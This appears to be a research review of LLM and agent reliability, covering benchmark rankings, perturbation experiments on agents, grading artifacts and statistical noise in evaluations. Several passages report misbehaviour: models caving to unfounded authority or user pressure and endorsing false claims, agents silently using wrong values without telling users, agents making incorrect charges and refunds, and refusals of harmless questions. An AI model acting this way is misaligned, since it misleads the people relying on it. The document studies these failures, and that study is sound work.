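| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.0% | 88.9% | 71.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads all 18 models in three of the four categories and ties for first in the fourth, reasoning and language. It therefore dominates on this measure at the highest reasoning effort tested, which is evidence against the claim that no model dominates.

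GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the nearest models is uncertain, however. In math, it is 0.8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Neon, and its 95% interval (95.0% to 100%) lies entirely within Neon's. In vision, its interval (82.4% to 98.0%) overlaps GPT-6.2 Sol's (71.2% to 90.8%) but lies entirely above Claude Fable 5.2's. Over the whole exam, its interval overlaps those of only the next three models. All the models answered the same questions, so comparing them directly, family by family, might separate the leaders more clearly.

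The lead also depends on the measure and the setting. GPT-6.2 Sol is slightly more likely to get a question right at least once in four tries (98.4% versus 97.9%), and the order of the top models changes at low reasoning effort.

The ranking can also change on other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra is 20 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on family pass^4, but in *FinancialAuditBench* Claude Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 13%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded all 20 times on 47.5% of them and GPT-6 Astra on 46.9%, although GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on Google's exam and Claude Opus 5 scored 47.3%. These comparisons show that a large lead on easy questions may not carry over to longer tasks, though they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would lose its lead.

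An independent test of easy questions found no overall winner among earlier models. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used 235 tasks from students at EPFL, a Swiss university, who looked for problems that people find easy and leading chatbots get wrong. On text questions, GPT-5.5 scored 84.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 83.3%, a gap too small to show which is better. On questions with images, Gemini led by 66.9% to 58.7%, but with only about 40 such questions, chance could explain that gap too. The test left out Anthropic's models and predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so it can't settle whether any current model dominates.

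GPT-6.2 Astra's score is equivalent to failing about ten of the 136 families, and the top of its 95% interval is below 97%. A company that needs a model to be right every time on 99% of such families could not rely on any of the 18 models.

### Most errors involve images

More than half of the families, 79 out of 136, include images. The nine best models score 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. GPT-6.2 Astra scores only eight points lower on families with images than on text-only ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 points lower.

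The best model scores about 97% on text-only families, equivalent to failing fewer than two of 57. The exam is therefore much stronger evidence that the model is unreliable with pictures than that it is unreliable with text. A company that gives its model only written questions should not treat the overall 92.4% as an estimate of how the model will perform.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of cases, the answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle after someone had changed its key condition.

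Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned these causes, and Kelly and colleagues spot-checked them by hand. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and chose the same cause 84% of the time. The two judges attributed almost the same share of wrong answers to visual perception, 73% and 72%. However, this share mainly describes weaker models, because the two lowest-ranked models produced about a third of the 5,552 wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 73. GPT-6.2 Astra's weakest category was reasoning and language, where its score is equivalent to failing two of 18 families.

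People and models find different questions difficult. On the original questions from all 315 families, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on math and rule-following (76%). In the final exam, models answered 98% of the math questions and 83% of the vision questions correctly. A user who judges a task by how easy it seems may therefore trust a model most where it is least reliable.

### Why the scores need careful reading

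The exam does not estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Every question was included because at least one model had already failed it, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of equally easy questions. The selection may also affect the ranking. The final panel had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so a question that only OpenAI's models failed had fewer chances to be included. This may help OpenAI's later models if they share the strengths and weaknesses of earlier ones. Kelly and colleagues note that 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection had ended. Few questions were therefore chosen because a tested model had failed them, but newer models may still share their predecessors' weaknesses.

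The variants can also have different correct answers, so they don't preserve the original question's meaning. In one family, the original question asks for the color of the second letter of each word in a picture. The variants use other pictures and ask about the third letter, the vowels or the second consonant. A model that gets one of these wrong has failed to apply a skill consistently, which is different from changing its answer because someone reworded the question. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.5% on repeats of a single question, where this problem doesn't arise.

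The human baseline does not show that people are more reliable than the best models. Each person answered only the original question in a family, once, so nobody measured how often a person gets 16 out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try score is higher than the human score of 90.8%, even though choosing questions that at least three of four people had solved raised the human score. Differences in how hard people found the questions don't explain the models' inconsistency. Among the 86 families whose original question all four people solved, the gap between how often models succeeded at least once and how often they succeeded every time was almost the same as on the full exam.

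Google made the exam and tested its own models on it. It also used Gemini to create most of the pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers. The results show no obvious favoritism, since OpenAI's models took first, second and fourth place. Claude Fable 5.2 checked the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly correct, but that check would not catch wrong answers that Gemini had marked right.

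A 3% error rate in marking could still matter for the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, because the rate could be much higher among its few failures. Across all 18 models, 3% amounts to about 167 answers, more than twice as many as Astra got wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that this problem can be serious on easy tests. They inspected apparent mistakes by hand in 15 older benchmarks. On SVAMP, a set of elementary math problems, faulty questions or answers in the benchmark caused 77% of the models' apparent errors. After they corrected the tests, almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark.

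The exam counts a refusal as a failure, and only Anthropic's models refused any questions. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%, still 25 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Refusing a harmless question fails the user, but a refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer, and a company can pass the question to a person.

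## Do models stay robust in long conversations and agent tasks?

In two recent comparisons of agents, every model did worse on average when something in its task was slightly wrong. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol kept the highest score under perturbation on both sets of tasks, but its leads were too small to trust. In the other, the leading model changed with the perturbation.

### Where an agent can go wrong

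Each question in Google's exam contains everything a model needs to answer it, but an agent has to combine information from the four sources that Xu and colleagues perturb: the request, the procedures, the earlier context and the tool descriptions. A customer-service agent that reads an outdated policy may approve a refund that the current rules forbid, even if the customer's request is clear and the agent follows the policy exactly.

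An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so a mistake can cause later errors, unlike a wrong answer to a single question. An agent that writes a wrong figure into a spreadsheet may read it back ten steps later and treat it as fact. An agent may also choose a search that doesn't return the document it needs.

Xu and colleagues describe an agent that had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The target company earned 466 million dollars a year, the buyer was paying 4.5 times those earnings, and the market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its own earnings. The correct answer was therefore (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about 5,872 million dollars, and the agent calculated it correctly when its notes from an earlier conversation were complete. The perturbation removed the 17.1 from those notes, although the figure still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent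 could open. The agent searched the deck only for the earnings, multiplied them by 4.5 and reported the purchase price, 2,097 million dollars. It did not reread the deck or ask the user.

### Ten models on two sets of tasks

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on 25 professional tasks from APEX-Agents and 25 tasks from Toolathlon, which requires long sequences of operations in realistic software. Each model attempted every task once without perturbation and once under each of the twelve families of perturbation, for a total of 300 perturbed runs per model on each benchmark. APEX-Agents gives partial credit, while Toolathlon counts only complete success.

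| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Relative degradation | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
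| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |

The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a relative drop of 26.4%.

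No model lost the smallest share of its score on both benchmarks, and a model's loss on one was almost no guide to its loss on the other. Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share on APEX-Agents, where it started very low, but came sixth on Toolathlon. Claude Opus 5 lost the smallest share on Toolathlon but came sixth on APEX-Agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost the largest share on APEX-Agents, nearly half its score, but came fourth on Toolathlon. The rank correlation between the two orderings is about 0.05, close to the zero we would expect if they were unrelated.

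The rankings by perturbed score agree better, with a correlation of about 0.58. GPT-5.6-Sol comes first in both, so it leads in every condition if we treat each benchmark's average as a single condition. Its leads are small, at 0.3 points over DeepSeek-V4-Pro on APEX-Agents and 1.4 points over Claude Opus 5 on Toolathlon, which is about four runs in 300. It no longer leads in every condition if we also count the clean tasks, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat it by 88.0 to 85.5 on clean APEX-Agents. Another model may also lead under some families of perturbation, but Xu and colleagues have separate scores for each family on both benchmarks for only five models, and GPT-5.6-Sol is not among them.

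### Could 25 tasks produce this disagreement by chance?

Chance could explain much of the disagreement about which model loses least. Relative degradation depends on the clean score, which on Toolathlon comes from one attempt at each of 25 tasks, so a single task moves that score by four percentage points. This is a large share of the score for most models, since nine of the ten solved only three to eight tasks. GLM-5.1 solved six and lost 22.1% under perturbation. If it had solved five, with the same perturbed score, its loss would have been 6.5%, the smallest of all. Claude Opus 5 solved eight and lost 11.6%. With nine it would have lost 21.4%, and with seven its perturbed score would have been slightly higher than its clean one.

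The correlation of 0.05 is also very imprecise because it is based on only ten models. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so models that hold up well on one kind of work may still tend to hold up well on the other. The 25 Toolathlon tasks are those, out of 79, for which Xu and colleagues could complete every run within their computing budget, so they are not a random sample.

Some differences between models are too large to be due to chance. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41 points, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost fewer than four. Two models from the same company can therefore differ greatly in robustness on the same kind of work, though this experiment is too small to show which of the ten models is the most robust.

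The two DeepSeek models are one point apart on a widely used index of model capability, so general ability didn't explain the difference between them. Across all ten models, the more capable ones tended to lose less. The rank correlations between capability and robustness were about 0.3 on APEX-Agents and 0.4 on Toolathlon, but neither was statistically significant with so few models.

### The most damaging perturbations

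Among the five models with separate scores for each family of perturbation, the most harmful perturbation depended on the tasks. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more damage than any other perturbation. On APEX-Agents, several perturbations did similar damage, and errors in the written procedures did slightly more than the rest. Agents could ask the simulated user for the missing information, so the Toolathlon result partly reflects how readily they ask questions.

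APEX-Agents tasks have no earlier conversations, so a language model wrote some for the context tests and then added flaws to them. If the clean runs left out the intact version of the same conversation, some of the measured loss may come from the extra text rather than from the flaws.

A small change to a tool can do more harm than a large one. When Xu and colleagues tested Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description, for example to claim that a file reader opens only certain types of file, lowered the success rate by 21.1 points. Removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 points, and adding one that didn't exist lowered it by 4.3. They suggest that agents can detect a missing or nonexistent tool and work around it, while a tool with a false description still runs and gives no error message. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because a drop of 21.1 points is four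 tasks out of 19, and a drop of 5.3 is one.

Perturbations can also increase the number of tokens a model uses to complete a task. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens on average to complete a perturbed task than a clean one. The median hardly changed, so the increase came from a few very long runs. A company that looked only at success rates would miss this increase.

To see whether agents notice when something is wrong, Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after completing the clean version. In 27 runs, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt, and in one, it identified a problem but stopped without asking the user or checking the source. In 13 of the 30 runs, its first visible mistake was to accept a wrong value and use it in later steps.

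In a similar case from a legal task, the notes directed the agent to an internal policy instead of earlier filings. The agent read a lawyer's draft memo but never opened the final version, and it wrongly concluded that the company had to make another filing.

The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often the agent noticed a flaw and recovered. Some of the perturbations also add only irrelevant text, so the agent has no false statement to detect. And the audit explains little of the model's 41-point loss on APEX-Agents. Only ten of the 30 failures came from that benchmark, and ten failures in 300 runs can account for at most 3.3 points. The rest of the loss presumably came from work that earned less partial credit than before.

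### Agents recover better from failures they can see

Rabanser and colleagues report much smaller losses. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They used 26 of τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks, excluding 24 in which an earlier review had found errors.

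They made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, changed the names and formats that the tools used, and reworded each task five times. For each kind of change, they divided accuracy on the changed tasks by accuracy on the original tasks and capped the result at 1, so a score of 0.90 means a relative drop of 10%. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, gives the scores for all 15 agents, which average 0.97 for tool failures, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for rewording.

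Agents cope better with a broken tool than with a reworded request. Rewording did little harm to most leading models on the customer-service tasks in τ-bench, but it hurt several badly on the open-ended research tasks in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On a research task, a slightly different reading of the question may lead the agent to start a different web search and move further from the answer with every step.

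Xu and colleagues found much larger losses, probably because their perturbations were of a different kind. An agent receives an error message when a tool times out and can try again, and it loses no information when a tool returns the same data in a different order. But many of the perturbations in *AgentPerturb* remove or falsify information without any error message. This suggests that agents recover fairly well from failures they can see but often miss the others. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Rabanser and colleagues warn that their perturbations cover a small part of what agents encounter in actual use.

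### Accuracy has risen faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues use twelve metrics to measure robustness, consistency, predictability and safety. Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety depends on how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The overall reliability score averages the first three, and the researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

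Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across runs, but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

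Part of the gap between the two trends comes from how the score is calculated. For each task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the outcome is the same every time. The least accurate agent on Princeton University's tracker completes only 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15. Its overall reliability is 0.69, compared with 0.87 for the best agent. Because even a very weak agent can score 0.69, overall reliability has limited room to rise as models improve.

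More accurate agents also tend to be more reliable. The six most accurate agents on the tracker are the six most reliable. The results therefore show that reliability does improve as models get better, but more slowly than their accuracy would suggest.

More worrying for users, the agents' confidence ratings often don't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then calculated how often a successful attempt received a higher rating than a failed one. Random ratings would score 0.5. The best score was 0.75, but the most accurate agent, which completes 80.0% of tasks, scored 0.54, so a company could not rely on that agent's ratings to decide which of its work to check.

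In the tracker, a different agent leads on each of consistency, predictability, robustness and safety. Each lead is only 0.01 or 0.02, so the exact order means little. The agent with the highest robustness, 0.99, completes just 50.3% of tasks.

### Scientific tasks and delayed errors

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, tracked the effects of perturbations across longer tasks. They turned 620 problems in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics into tasks of 3 to 13 turns, in which later turns depend on earlier results. They introduced one of 13 types of perturbation into each task and compared each of eight models with its own performance on the unperturbed tasks, repeating every condition three times. A solution counted as correct only if human reviewers and an automatic judge both accepted the answer and the reasoning. The judge was Claude Opus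 5, one of the eight models tested, but the reviewers could reject any solution it accepted.

Accuracy fell much more when a perturbation changed the meaning of the task. Replacing a scientific term with an equivalent one, converting units and changing the symbols for variables each lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 5.6 points on average. Leaving out a condition the agent needed lowered it by 21.5 points, and unreliable data lowered it by 44.5. The largest loss, 66.7 points, came from prompts that treated a correlation as proof of a cause.

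These larger losses reflect something other than sensitivity to wording. In the last case, for example, an agent had already concluded that an experiment could not show whether a treatment had removed a bacterium's drug resistance. When next asked what causal effect the experiment demonstrated, the agent accepted the question's false premise and answered that the treatment had eliminated the resistance. People do include false premises in their instructions, so the result matters in practice, but it doesn't show that harmless changes cause losses of this size.

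Being able to see a conflict did not always keep an agent accurate. When two sources disagreed, accuracy fell by only 5.7 points, much less than when the data were unreliable. But it fell by 51.4 points when a statement contradicted one of the agent's own earlier results, even though the agent could still see that result.

### Does one scientific agent lead throughout?

Lyu and colleagues group the perturbations by the stage of work they affect: understanding the problem, handling evidence, reasoning, and forming a conclusion. Claude Opus 5 lost the fewest points of accuracy in the first three stages. In the fourth, it lost 29.4 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 23.1, so no model was the most robust in all four stages.

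The model with the highest perturbed accuracy changes more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored highest with unfamiliar terminology (89.9%), GPT-5.6 with conflicting sources (92.1%), Gemini 3.1 Pro with contradictions of earlier steps (44.4%) and Claude Opus 5 with confusion between correlation and cause (31.8%). Three of these four leads are less than 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was first or close behind in those three conditions, but it trailed Gemini by 5.4 points with contradictory steps. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.7 points when the terminology changed, but its perturbed accuracy of 81.0% was almost nine points below DeepSeek's. These wider gaps are better evidence than the narrow leads that no single model led throughout.

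GPT-5.6 also scored higher than Claude Opus 5 on the clean versions of the false-premise tasks, 96.4% to 89.1%. When the researchers added the false premises, GPT-5.6 fell 31.1 points to 65.4%, while Claude fell 16.9 points to 72.2%. Someone who chose a model by its clean score would therefore have picked the one that did worse when the task contained a mistake.

### Errors that are hard to notice

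An agent can still appear to be making normal progress after its work has gone wrong. When the data was unreliable, accuracy fell by 34 to 53 points across all eight models, but the share of turns in which they completed the current step and produced something for the next one fell by less than four points.

The first sign of a failure could also appear well after its cause, because the bad information did no visible harm until the agent needed it. Lyu and colleagues compared each perturbed run with its clean version to find the first turn that differed in quality. That turn came at least two turns after the perturbation in 58% of the failures from unreliable data and 74% of those from wrong citations.

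Agents seldom recovered once an error's effects spread beyond the turn in which they first appeared. In 82.9% of these cases, the effects lasted to the end of the task. Repeating a perturbation made some failures more common. On tasks where the researchers could insert the same kind of contradiction several times, one contradiction lowered accuracy by about 59 points and three lowered it by 76.

Several types of perturbation did more damage late in a task than early, even though more of the work depends on the early ones. A change in terminology lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points near the start of a task and 9.6 near the end, and a change of units lowered it by 3.7 and 10.9. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an agent has less opportunity to check or correct its work when the change comes late.

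### Pressure during a conversation

A user can also make a model abandon a correct answer. One perturbation in the scientific tasks was an appeal to authority without evidence. In one example, an agent had correctly calculated that a spacecraft would take about 259 days to travel from Earth to Mars on a particular route. The agent was then told in a note, with no new calculation, that a panel of senior experts accepted a figure based on the full orbit, which is twice as long. It changed its answer to 519 days. Pressure of this kind reduced average accuracy from 89.1% to 35.8%.

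Ordinary users may apply similar pressure by repeating a mistaken belief or arguing for it. An experiment reported in University of Arizona News' *Study* tested seven models in long conversations of this sort. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse the repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics. The researchers infer that more training data on a topic makes a model harder to mislead.

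Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement as the conversation went on, so the answer a user took away would depend on when the conversation stopped. Marvin Slepian, the senior researcher and a cardiologist, considers this especially dangerous when someone relies on a model for a critical decision.

A model also needs to be able to change its answers, because users are sometimes right. The Arizona team therefore gave the models a second chance to correct their errors. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most resistant to false statements, did not, so no model came first on both measures.

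The experiment is weak evidence about current systems, since developers have replaced all seven models with newer ones. Its ranking of DeepSeek-R1 as the easiest model to persuade is also doubtful, because it resulted mainly from the model's frequent sarcasm, which the researchers could not reliably interpret.

A user can pressure a model into accepting a false claim without arguing for it. Stuff (2026) describes a test in which a model first produces true and false statements about a film or book, then checks in a separate conversation whether each one is true. The researchers then mention one of the false statements in passing, for example by saying how much they love a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes went along with a statement they had already identified as false. Lack of knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain the mistake, and a test that asked only the direct question would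 have missed it.

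## How much of the fragility comes from the tests themselves?

Faulty grading and chance explain much of the fragility in published results, especially large swings in average scores and some changes in ranking. But when researchers grade answers by meaning and repeat every run, harmless changes still alter a model's answers to some questions.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the apparent sensitivity to the prompt comes from errors in marking the models' answers. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, putting each question into 12 templates without changing the question itself. A template is the text around a question, such as the instructions, the labels on the answer options and the form the reply should take. One template labels the options A to D and asks for a reply beginning "I have chosen option".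 Another numbers the options 1 to 4 and ends with "Response:".

Automatic marking can fail when a model phrases a correct answer differently. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, the usual software counts the words the model's answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", it gets half marks. A template that led a model to write numbers as words would lower its score without making it less accurate.

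Multiple-choice tests have a related problem. The scoring software often ignores the model's written reply and takes the option the model gives the highest probability. If the template tells the model to start with "I have chosen", those probabilities may poorly predict the answer it would write.

Hua and colleagues compared these conventional methods with an LLM judge, a language model that sees the question and the correct answer and decides whether a reply is right. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, Google's Gemma 2 scored anywhere from 25% to 90% with conventional scoring, depending on the template. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average, was 28 percentage points. With the judge, it was half a point, around an average of 90%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so with the worst template, conventional scoring was probably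 not measuring what the model knew.

Rankings became steadier too. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from about 0.30 to 0.92. The judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the seven models in the test, but results were nearly the same with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The standard deviation for Llama 2, an older model, fell from 14 points to 2, which suggests that the improvement came from better marking rather than newer models.

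Conventional software that recognizes equivalent expressions can work as well as an LLM judge. MATH, a set of competition problems, already uses such software, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

Some rankings stayed unstable even with better marking. For the same four open models, the rank correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, but from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. With the three commercial models included, the GPQA correlation was 0.90, probably because those models scored well above the others and so rarely changed places with them.

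The experiment is also limited to templates. Hua and colleagues didn't misspell questions or replace words with synonyms, and a better judge can't help a model that has misread a misspelled question. Their results therefore cast most doubt on experiments that vary the format and mark answers automatically, such as *Brittlebench*, where Romanou and colleagues probably counted many of Claude Opus 4.5's formatting failures as wrong answers.

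### Human graders still saw answers change

Hua and colleagues also had three students grade answers by hand. For each benchmark, the students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that templates matter little, but on the other 27%, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others.

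The share of questions with no change ranged from 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, to 52% on GPQA. The models always chose their most probable next token, which removes most of the random variation between runs, so the templates probably caused most of the changes. On MATH, however, the templates also contained different worked examples. On NarrativeQA, the graders often disagreed with one another, so inconsistent grading may explain some of the changes.

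Agreement across 12 templates is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 2.6% chance of error on each template would be right on all 12 only about 73% of the time. On ARC-Challenge, where Gemma 2's average accuracy varied by only half a point, the answers to 14% of the questions the students graded still changed between right and wrong.

### Flips that better marking does not remove

Zhang and colleagues' nonsense-text experiment is a stronger test of whether the changes are real, because they graded every reply with a language model and measured how much results would vary by chance alone. They ran each question 20 times alone and 20 times after nonsense text, using each of ten passages of about 10,000 tokens twice. The table shows their GPQA results in percentage points.

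| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Size expected from chance | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.8 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.6 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.0 | 13.9 | 2.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.1 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 |

Grok 4.20's gains and losses nearly canceled out, but its success rate on a typical question changed by 6.6 points more than chance would explain.

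The values in the chance column are large because the measure counts the size of each change and ignores its direction. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 points on average, even when the question stays the same. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly drawing two groups from the runs without nonsense text and treating them as "before" and "after". For GPT-OSS-120B, chance accounted for most of the apparent instability.

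The remaining changes recur across runs, as real effects should. When Zhang and colleagues split the runs in half, the changes in success rate on individual questions in one half correlated with those in the other at an average of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro and 0.62 on GPQA. Ambiguous questions don't explain the changes either. Three language models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked information, and the number of flags a question received didn't predict how much GPT-5.4's success rate on it changed.

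The harm can be severe on a small share of questions. GPT-5.4's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by only 2.1 points, but on the worst-affected tenth of the questions it fell by 26 points after the correction for chance. Using the same runs to choose the worst questions and measure the loss could exaggerate it, so Zhang and colleagues also chose the questions with half of the runs and measured the loss with the other half, which gave 29 points.

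The main runs turned reasoning off or set it to the lowest level available, so they may overstate how unstable these models are in normal use. Long passages of nonsense are also rare in practice, although random web pages and earlier questions and answers caused similar instability in GPT-5.4.

### Which questions are hard depends on the prompt

If a model's answers change with the prompt, a single run is a poor guide to which questions are hard for it. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) measured how poor by testing 15 small open models on ARC-Easy, a set of relatively easy science questions. The study combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options, and ran each combination with and without two worked examples, for a total of 32 configurations. Repeating a configuration always gave the same answers, so every difference came from the prompt.

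They then calculated the reliability of item difficulty, where an item is a single question:

reliability = Q/(Q + E)

Q is the variance between questions in how often the model answers them correctly across all configurations. E is the variance specific to one configuration, after removing the effect of prompts that make every question easier or harder. A reliability of 1 would mean the same questions were hard for the model under every prompt.

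Under a single configuration, no model's reliability exceeded 0.65 on ARC-Easy or 0.62 on three other benchmarks. At least 35% of the variation between questions in a single run therefore came from the choice of prompt. A company that used one run to list the questions its model couldn't answer would get a noticeably different list with another prompt.

Averaging over several prompts helps. If the reliability under one configuration is r, the reliability of an average over K configurations is:

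Kr/(1 + (K − 1)r)

With r = 0.65, four configurations raise the reliability to 0.88.

Part of the low reliability may come from the scoring. Li and Ni took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, a type of scoring that Hua and colleagues found exaggerates sensitivity. The largest model they tested had only 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to leading commercial systems.

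One of Li and Ni's own results shows how much a test's format can matter. Without worked examples, Llama 3.2 3B beat Qwen2 1.5B by 3.8 points on ARC-Easy. With two examples placed before each question, it lost by 16.6 points. But when Li and Ni presented the same two examples as earlier turns in a conversation, Llama's accuracy recovered from 67% to 89%. Across all four benchmarks, the worked examples reversed the order of 16 of 270 pairs of models. Llama 3.2 3B was in 15 of those pairs, so most of the reversals may reflect its trouble with that format.

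### How chance reorders models

Two models can also change places with no help from the prompt. Suppose their true accuracies are 80% and 79%, and each answers a separate set of 1,000 questions. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas, where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. Using 80% for both models makes almost no difference:

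standard error of one score = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1000) ≈ 1.265 points

standard error of the difference = √(1.265² + 1.265²) ≈ 1.79 points

The true gap of one point is 0.56 standard errors (1/1.79). A normally distributed quantity falls at least that far below its average about 29% of the time, so the weaker model will score higher in about 29% of such tests.

Giving both models the same questions lowers this figure. If the set happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. When r is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions, the standard error becomes:

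√(1.265² + 1.265² − 2r × 1.265²)

If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is 1.265 points, and the models' order reverses about 21% of the time. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, which correspond to reversal rates of about 25% and 15%, respectively. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of their difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which matches the calculation for a correlation of 0.5.

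The clean and perturbed versions of a robustness test share the same underlying questions, so only variation between runs can reorder the models by chance. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation by having 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each. For the typical model, it was about a quarter of the total variation. If the share is also a quarter for two models whose long-run scores on 1,000 questions are one point apart, their order will differ between two runs of the same test 23% of the time. With six models spaced one point apart, repeating the test would change the ranking roughly three times in four.

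A count of ranking changes therefore means little without a baseline from repeated runs of the unperturbed test. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so it is unclear how much of their 63% is due to chance. However, many of their models had scores far enough apart to make chance swaps less likely than in this example.

*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, reran its original prompts as a baseline before testing whether paraphrases changed its ranking of six systems. On one measure, paraphrasing reversed the order of one of the 15 pairs of systems, but the original prompts had not clearly separated those two either.

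Li and Ni ran a similar check by comparing each model with itself. They split the model's 16 combinations of wording and option order into two halves and tested whether one half did better. When they pooled the results with and without worked examples, they found a false winner in 18.7% of the splits. Requiring a clear lead both with and without the examples reduced this to 3.6%.

### What a sound robustness test needs

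Before running any models, a tester has to check that every altered question still has the same correct answer. Otherwise the test may mark a model wrong for correctly answering the altered question. People should review at least a sample of the changes, particularly those that substitute synonyms or delete words.

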